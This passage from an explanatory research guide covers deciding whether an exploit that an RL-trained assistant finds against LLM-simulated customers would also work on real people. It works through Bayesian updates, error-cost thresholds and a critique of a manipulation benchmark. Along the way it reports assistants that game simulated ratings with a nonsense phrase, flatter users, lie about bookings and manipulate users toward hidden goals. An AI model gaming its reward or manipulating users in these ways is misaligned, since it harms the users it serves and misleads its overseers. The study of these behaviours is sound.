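| Rarely or never | Yes | A real weakness in a few people, or in a situation that the records seldom include | Search among the people and situations the policy targets |
| Yes | No | An artifact that happens to match the human rate | Change what drives the simulated response and see whether people's responses change too |
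| Rarely or never | No | An artifact | Try one simulator of a different kind |

For a message that nobody has ever seen, the team has only the mechanism to go on.

### A rare response with a clear human cause

A response can be rare because the situation that prompts it is rare. For example, the simulated users of Williams and colleagues praised the assistant for a failed booking. A site's logs may contain few customers who did the same, because bookings seldom fail.

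The simulated user's response may also be an extreme form of one that is common in people. Few people would thank an assistant for encouraging them to gamble, but milder flattery works on many. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to several versions of a language model. Training on people's preferences made the model more flattering and more likely to seek a relationship with the user, and both traits raised its short-term ratings.

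People sometimes react to a message by no longer replying. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Customers who weren't going to buy would say they were busy and then go silent. If a pushy message drives people away, a search of their replies will miss the customers who left.

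A clear human cause should therefore outweigh a low count until the team has searched the right group. The cause counts as clear only if the response passed the mechanism tests, however believable the explanation sounds. If the team finds no cases among thousands of people in the targeted group, the rule of three sets an upper limit on how common the response can be in that group.

### A common response with the wrong cause

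A close match between simulated and real rates is easy to overrate, because it may hold in only one situation. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took 1,777 real conversations in which an AI assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and had a simulator based on GPT-6 Luna write its own version of the user's next message. Simulated users disputed the assistant's reply 27.1 percent of the time after both challenges and endorsements. Real users disputed it 20.5 percent of the time after a challenge and 8.2 percent after an endorsement. The results for challenges alone would have suggested that the simulator only mildly exaggerates how often people disagree.

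Dividing the conversations by whether another model judged the assistant to be right reveals the cause.

| What the assistant did | Real users who disputed it | Simulated users who disputed it |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user and was right | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user and was wrong | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed a correct belief | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed a mistaken belief | 12.2% | 58.1% |

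People reacted mainly to disagreement, while the simulated users reacted mainly to factual errors and often corrected the belief they were supposed to hold. A team that tested only the situation in the first row would have missed this difference and trusted the simulator. A policy that flatters mistaken beliefs would meet far more resistance from the simulated users than from people, so training with this simulator could hide a real danger.

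Adjusting how often a simulator disputes replies doesn't fix the cause. When Huang showed the simulator examples of real users' replies, its overall rate moved closer to the human one, at about 24 percent, but it still didn't distinguish between challenges and endorsements. Telling it to use only what the user knew, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, restored the difference, but it still disputed 52.0 percent of mistaken challenges, compared with 53.7 percent before. Simulators based on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came close to the human difference without these changes, although they disputed replies far more often than people did. The exact percentages are uncertain because language models produced all the labels, and the judge of correctness belonged to the same family as the main simulator.

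The same problem appears outside arguments with an assistant. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three older models simulate 59,508 participants in an experiment on climate attitudes and behavior in 62 countries. How closely the simulated answers matched people's was almost unrelated to how accurately the models estimated the effects of the experiment's 11 interventions (rank correlation 0.10). Choosing the prompt that best reproduced the control group's answers made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons.

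The simulated customer can also turn into a different person, which *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calls user drift. A language model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out, and it may base those details on the assistant's message. An urgent notice could lead it to play a business traveler in a hurry, but the notice can't change why a real customer is traveling.

To detect drift, the team can ask the simulated customers something the message couldn't affect. Suppose 60 percent say they are traveling for work after the exploit and 30 percent after the control, and the rest of each group say they are on vacation. Half the sum of the absolute differences is 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.3), or 0.3. It would be 0 if the groups matched exactly, but chance alone keeps it slightly above 0 even without drift. To correct drift, the team can draw each customer's purpose from the pooled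 answers and write it into the prompt for both conditions. Lin and colleagues found that specifying relevant details in this way reduced the bias, but specifying less relevant ones sometimes increased it.

### The threshold for treating an exploit as real

The probability at which a team should act depends on the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that the exploit is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Treating the exploit as real costs (1 − p)F on average, and dismissing it costs pM. Treating it as real is cheaper when

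(1 − p)F < pM, or p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent, so the team should act on many exploits that are probably artifacts. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives a medical example of the same reasoning. A man who would have a biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 20 percent is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

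Estimates of how bad each kind of error would be are rough, so it helps to try several. The threshold is 20 percent if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) uses the same formula and warns that it becomes unreliable when the probabilities are overconfident.

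A test on people adds a third option. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, showed that a doctor should withhold treatment below one probability, treat without further testing above another, and test only in between. Suppose a test on people detects 80 percent of real exploits, wrongly flags 5 percent of artifacts and costs a tenth as much as a false alarm. With F = 1 and M = 9, the average cost of testing and following the result is

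0.1 + 0.2 × 9p + 0.05 × (1 − p) = 0.15 + 1.75p

That is less than the expected loss from dismissing the exploit, 9p, when p is above about 2 percent, and less than the expected loss from treating it as real, 1 − p, when p is below about 31 percent. So the test is worth running when p is between about 2 and 31 percent. While waiting for the result, the team should restrict the policy if p is above 10 percent.

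### A meaningless phrase that raises the score

Suppose the booking assistant starts writing "velvet harbor nine" before its offers, and simulated customers' average rating rises from 6 to 9 out of 10. All numbers in this example are invented. In new conversations, adding only the phrase raises the rating by 2.8 points. Customers can see the phrase, so a response to it is possible. One in ten of the nonsense exploits the team previously tried on people had worked, so the team starts with a 10 percent estimate that this one would too.

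To update this figure, the team converts it to odds, p / (1 − p), which gives 1/9, and then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the chance of the result if the exploit is real divided by the chance of the same result if the exploit is an artifact.

No customer has ever seen the phrase, so the records don't change the odds. The most plausible reason the phrase would work on customers is that they mistake it for a discount code. If so, other code-like phrases should work too, and the effect should fade when the assistant explains that there is no discount. The team finds that other code-like phrases don't work and that the effect doesn't fade after the explanation. It estimates a 10 percent chance of this outcome if the exploit is real and 60 percent if it is an artifact, for a ratio of 1/6.

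The team then tries a simulator fine-tuned on real customers' messages, after checking that it responds to an ordinary low-stock notice. The phrase has no effect on this simulator. The team estimates that a real exploit would fail this test 45 percent of the time and an artifact 90 percent of the time.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the exploit is real |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | 10% |
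| No records of the phrase | 1 | 10% |
| Other codes fail, and the explanation changes nothing | 1/6 | 1.8% |
| No effect on the fine-tuned simulator | 1/2 | 0.9% |

An estimate of 0.9 percent is too low to justify even a test on people, so the verdict is that the exploit is an artifact of the simulated user. A team with a starting estimate of 50 percent would instead end at about 8 percent, which is below the threshold for restricting the policy but high enough to justify a test.

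### An early suggestion that customers nearly always accept

Suppose the assistant recommends a hotel in its first message, before asking what the customer wants, and 95 of 100 simulated customers book it. When it lists the same hotel among five others without recommending any, 25 book it. These numbers are also invented. People often accept early suggestions in experiments, though less often than language models do, so the team starts at 50 percent.

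The team first checks for drift and finds that the recommendation makes more simulated customers say they are traveling for work. When the team holds the purpose of the trip constant, the effect shrinks from 70 points to 50.

In the site's records, customers booked recommended hotels more often than similar hotels without a recommendation. The site may have recommended better hotels, so this pattern is only twice as likely if the exploit is real as if it isn't. When the team shows the simulated customers an equally good hotel for 30 percent less, the effect of the recommendation falls to 20 points, as one would expect if they were using it as a shortcut rather than just obeying it. A simulator fine-tuned on another company's customers shows an effect of 15 points. The team considers each of the last two results three times as likely if the exploit is real.

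| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the exploit is real |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | 50% |
| More bookings of recommended hotels | 2 | 67% |
| Weaker effect when a better deal is visible | 3 | 86% |
| Smaller effect on the fine-tuned simulator | 3 | 95% |

The verdict is that the simulated user exaggerates a real human tendency. If similar messages on this site have had transfer ratios around 0.2, the team should expect the recommendation to raise real bookings by about 10 points, with a wide margin of error. The team can decide to act without testing on people, but it would need such a test to measure the effect.

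The effect of an early suggestion on simulated customers might need to be reduced more for reluctant customers than for keen ones. Chen gave a simulated customer each real conversation up to a certain point and had a model classify both the simulated and the real next message. For people who eventually bought, the simulated and real messages were about equally close to a purchase. Among those who never bought, real customers showed resistance in 25.1 percent of messages and simulated ones in 13.5 percent. After a sales pitch, simulated customers weighed the offer 75 percent of the time and real ones 45 percent.

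### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if one result doesn't help you predict another once you know whether the exploit is real. Otherwise the answer can be far off, as it can with medical tests. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes a stool test that detected nine of ten bowel cancers. If a repeat test were independent of the first, the two together should detect 99 percent. But the repeat missed the same patient, so the two together still detected only nine of ten.

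Suppose the team tests the early suggestion against a cheaper hotel, then a better located one, then one with higher reviews, and the effect weakens each time. Counting each result as a separate ratio of 3 would raise the probability from 67 to 98 percent. But a model that has learned the general rule that people reject bad deals would pass all three tests, whether or not it accepts early suggestions for the same reason people do. If the first result made the other two certain, they add no evidence, and the probability rises only to 86 percent.

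Double counting can also lead to a real exploit being dismissed. Suppose an exploit initially has a 50 percent chance of being real, then fails under each of three rewordings. Each failure is three times as likely if the exploit is an artifact. Multiplying all three ratios lowers the probability that it is real to under 4 percent. But if the simulator is just sensitive to wording in general, the three failures count as one piece of evidence, and the probability is 25 percent, well above the threshold.

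When two results are strongly correlated, a conservative solution is to count only one of them, as *Honey authenticity* suggests for laboratory tests of suspect honey. If nobody has measured the correlation, Fanshawe and colleagues recommend trying a range of values. If the decision changes within that range, the team needs a different kind of test, not another version of the same one.

### What to do after each verdict

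After finding an artifact, the team should repair the simulator, not just block the phrase, and retrain the policy from a version saved before the exploit appeared. The team should also check that the repaired simulator still responds to messages known to work on people, because repairs have side effects. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that telling a GPT-4o user to be less polite moved 11 of 18 tasks to a different level of difficulty. The simulator's predictions of success rates then improved for speakers of African American English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but worsened for speakers of standard American English and for Nigerian participants. When Chen told simulated customers that they could lose interest, the average error fell to a fifth of what it had been, but mostly because the simulator now made eventual buyers too reluctant.

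If the simulator exaggerates a real human tendency, the team should keep the tendency but reduce it to a more realistic strength. The team records both the simulated effect and the smaller one it expects in people, so that nobody later quotes the simulated 70 points as a prediction.

If the exploit could do serious harm and its effect on people is unknown, the team should restrict the policy and then test on people, using a harmless version where necessary. For the early suggestion, the team could require the assistant to ask about dates and budget before recommending anything. A rule against the exact wording would be too narrow, since the policy could learn to say the same thing differently.

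If the probability stays in the middle and the exploit can't be tested ethically, the team should record it as undecided, along with its text, the simulator version, the range of probabilities and the result that would settle the question. The restriction stays in place if the probability is above the 10 percent threshold.

### Why not remove every odd response

Training the simulator until it never does anything strange can hide exploits that would work on people. Suppose a team finds 100 odd responses, ten of which have human counterparts. Removing them all fixes 90 artifacts but deletes ten real warnings. If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, those ten misses do as much harm as treating all 90 artifacts as real. The harm is greater if the responses that look odd come from unusually vulnerable people.

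Removing bad examples from training may not remove the incentive to behave harmfully. After Williams and colleagues filtered out harmful conversations, the assistant still learned harmful behavior in some settings from the borderline conversations that remained.

Even an artifact is a reason to worry about the policy. The nonsense phrase shows that training rewards high ratings however the assistant gets them, so the same training could reward a trick that works on people. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behavior learned in one simulated setting carried over to similar settings, and often to quite different ones. One might object that the distinction between artifacts and human tendencies therefore doesn't matter, because the training is at fault either way.

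The objection is correct about the training, but the team also has to decide what to do about the exploit. Customers may need protection from the early suggestion but not from the phrase, and the team should train only the response to the phrase out of the simulator.

The experiments showing that bad behavior spreads used recognizably harmful behaviors, such as encouraging drug use or lying about a booking, so they are weaker evidence when the exploit is a meaningless phrase. A policy that learned to use such a phrase may have learned nothing about influencing people. To find out, the team can compare it with a version saved before the phrase appeared, testing both on other tasks with a repaired simulator. If the later version flatters or misleads users more often, it learned something general from the exploit.

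### Reassessing a benchmark of manipulation

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models for manipulation in 1,000 scenarios, such as a retiree choosing investments. GPT-4o played the user in four-turn conversations. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each model's use of 15 manipulation strategies and rated the user's resistance from 0 to 1. Across 65 averages, one for each model in each of five types of scenario, the correlation between manipulation and resistance was −0.89. Yue and colleagues conclude that stronger manipulation has a greater impact on the user.

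Part of that impact may come from the simulated user's instructions, which give the user a personality with certain weaknesses and a 30 to 60 percent probability of wavering when the AI targets those weaknesses. The instructions also tell the user to be critical of the AI's answers, but a user told to waver isn't good evidence that people would. The easiest test is to delete the line about wavering and rerun the conversations.

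The judge is another possible cause. It scores manipulation and resistance in the same output and reads the model's private reasoning, where the model plans how to reach a hidden goal. A manipulative plan could lead the judge to give a low resistance score even if the user's replies were the same. To check, researchers could attach the same user replies to more and less manipulative reasoning and see whether the resistance score changes. Chance is a less likely explanation. The 65 averages aren't independent, because each model supplies five of them, but a correlation of −0.89 would be very unlikely by chance even with 13 independent points.

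Human annotators scored 1,680 of the conversations, and their manipulation scores correlated with the judge's at 0.459. That moderately supports the benchmark's measure of what the models do, but it doesn't validate the resistance score. Agreement about a simulated conversation, however strong, also can't show how a person would have responded in it.

Existing evidence from people suggests a weaker link. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, telling a model to manipulate had no significant effect on how often people changed their beliefs, and the manipulation detectors that Shen and colleagues tried were poor predictors of persuasion. However, Kirk and colleagues found that GPT-4o, playing each of their 530 participants, roughly reproduced people's overall ranking of the models, though it predicted individual judgments poorly. The benchmark might therefore rank models correctly while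 getting the size of the impact wrong, but the ranking in the study by Kirk and colleagues was by preference, not by resistance to manipulation.

The verdict on impact is undecided. Some of these strategies probably sway some people, but the resistance score can't show how much they do or which strategy is worst. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users may not capture how real people resist. The mechanism tests are also missing. If false urgency works by exploiting impatience, it should work less well on a simulated user whose profile describes a patient person. Researchers could test this by swapping the profiles.

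They would then need to recruit people, who could choose between fictional products and rate each one before and after talking to an assistant. The assistant would give everyone the same advice but use emotional pressure on only half of them. Running the same conversations with GPT-4o as the customer would give the first transfer ratio for this benchmark.
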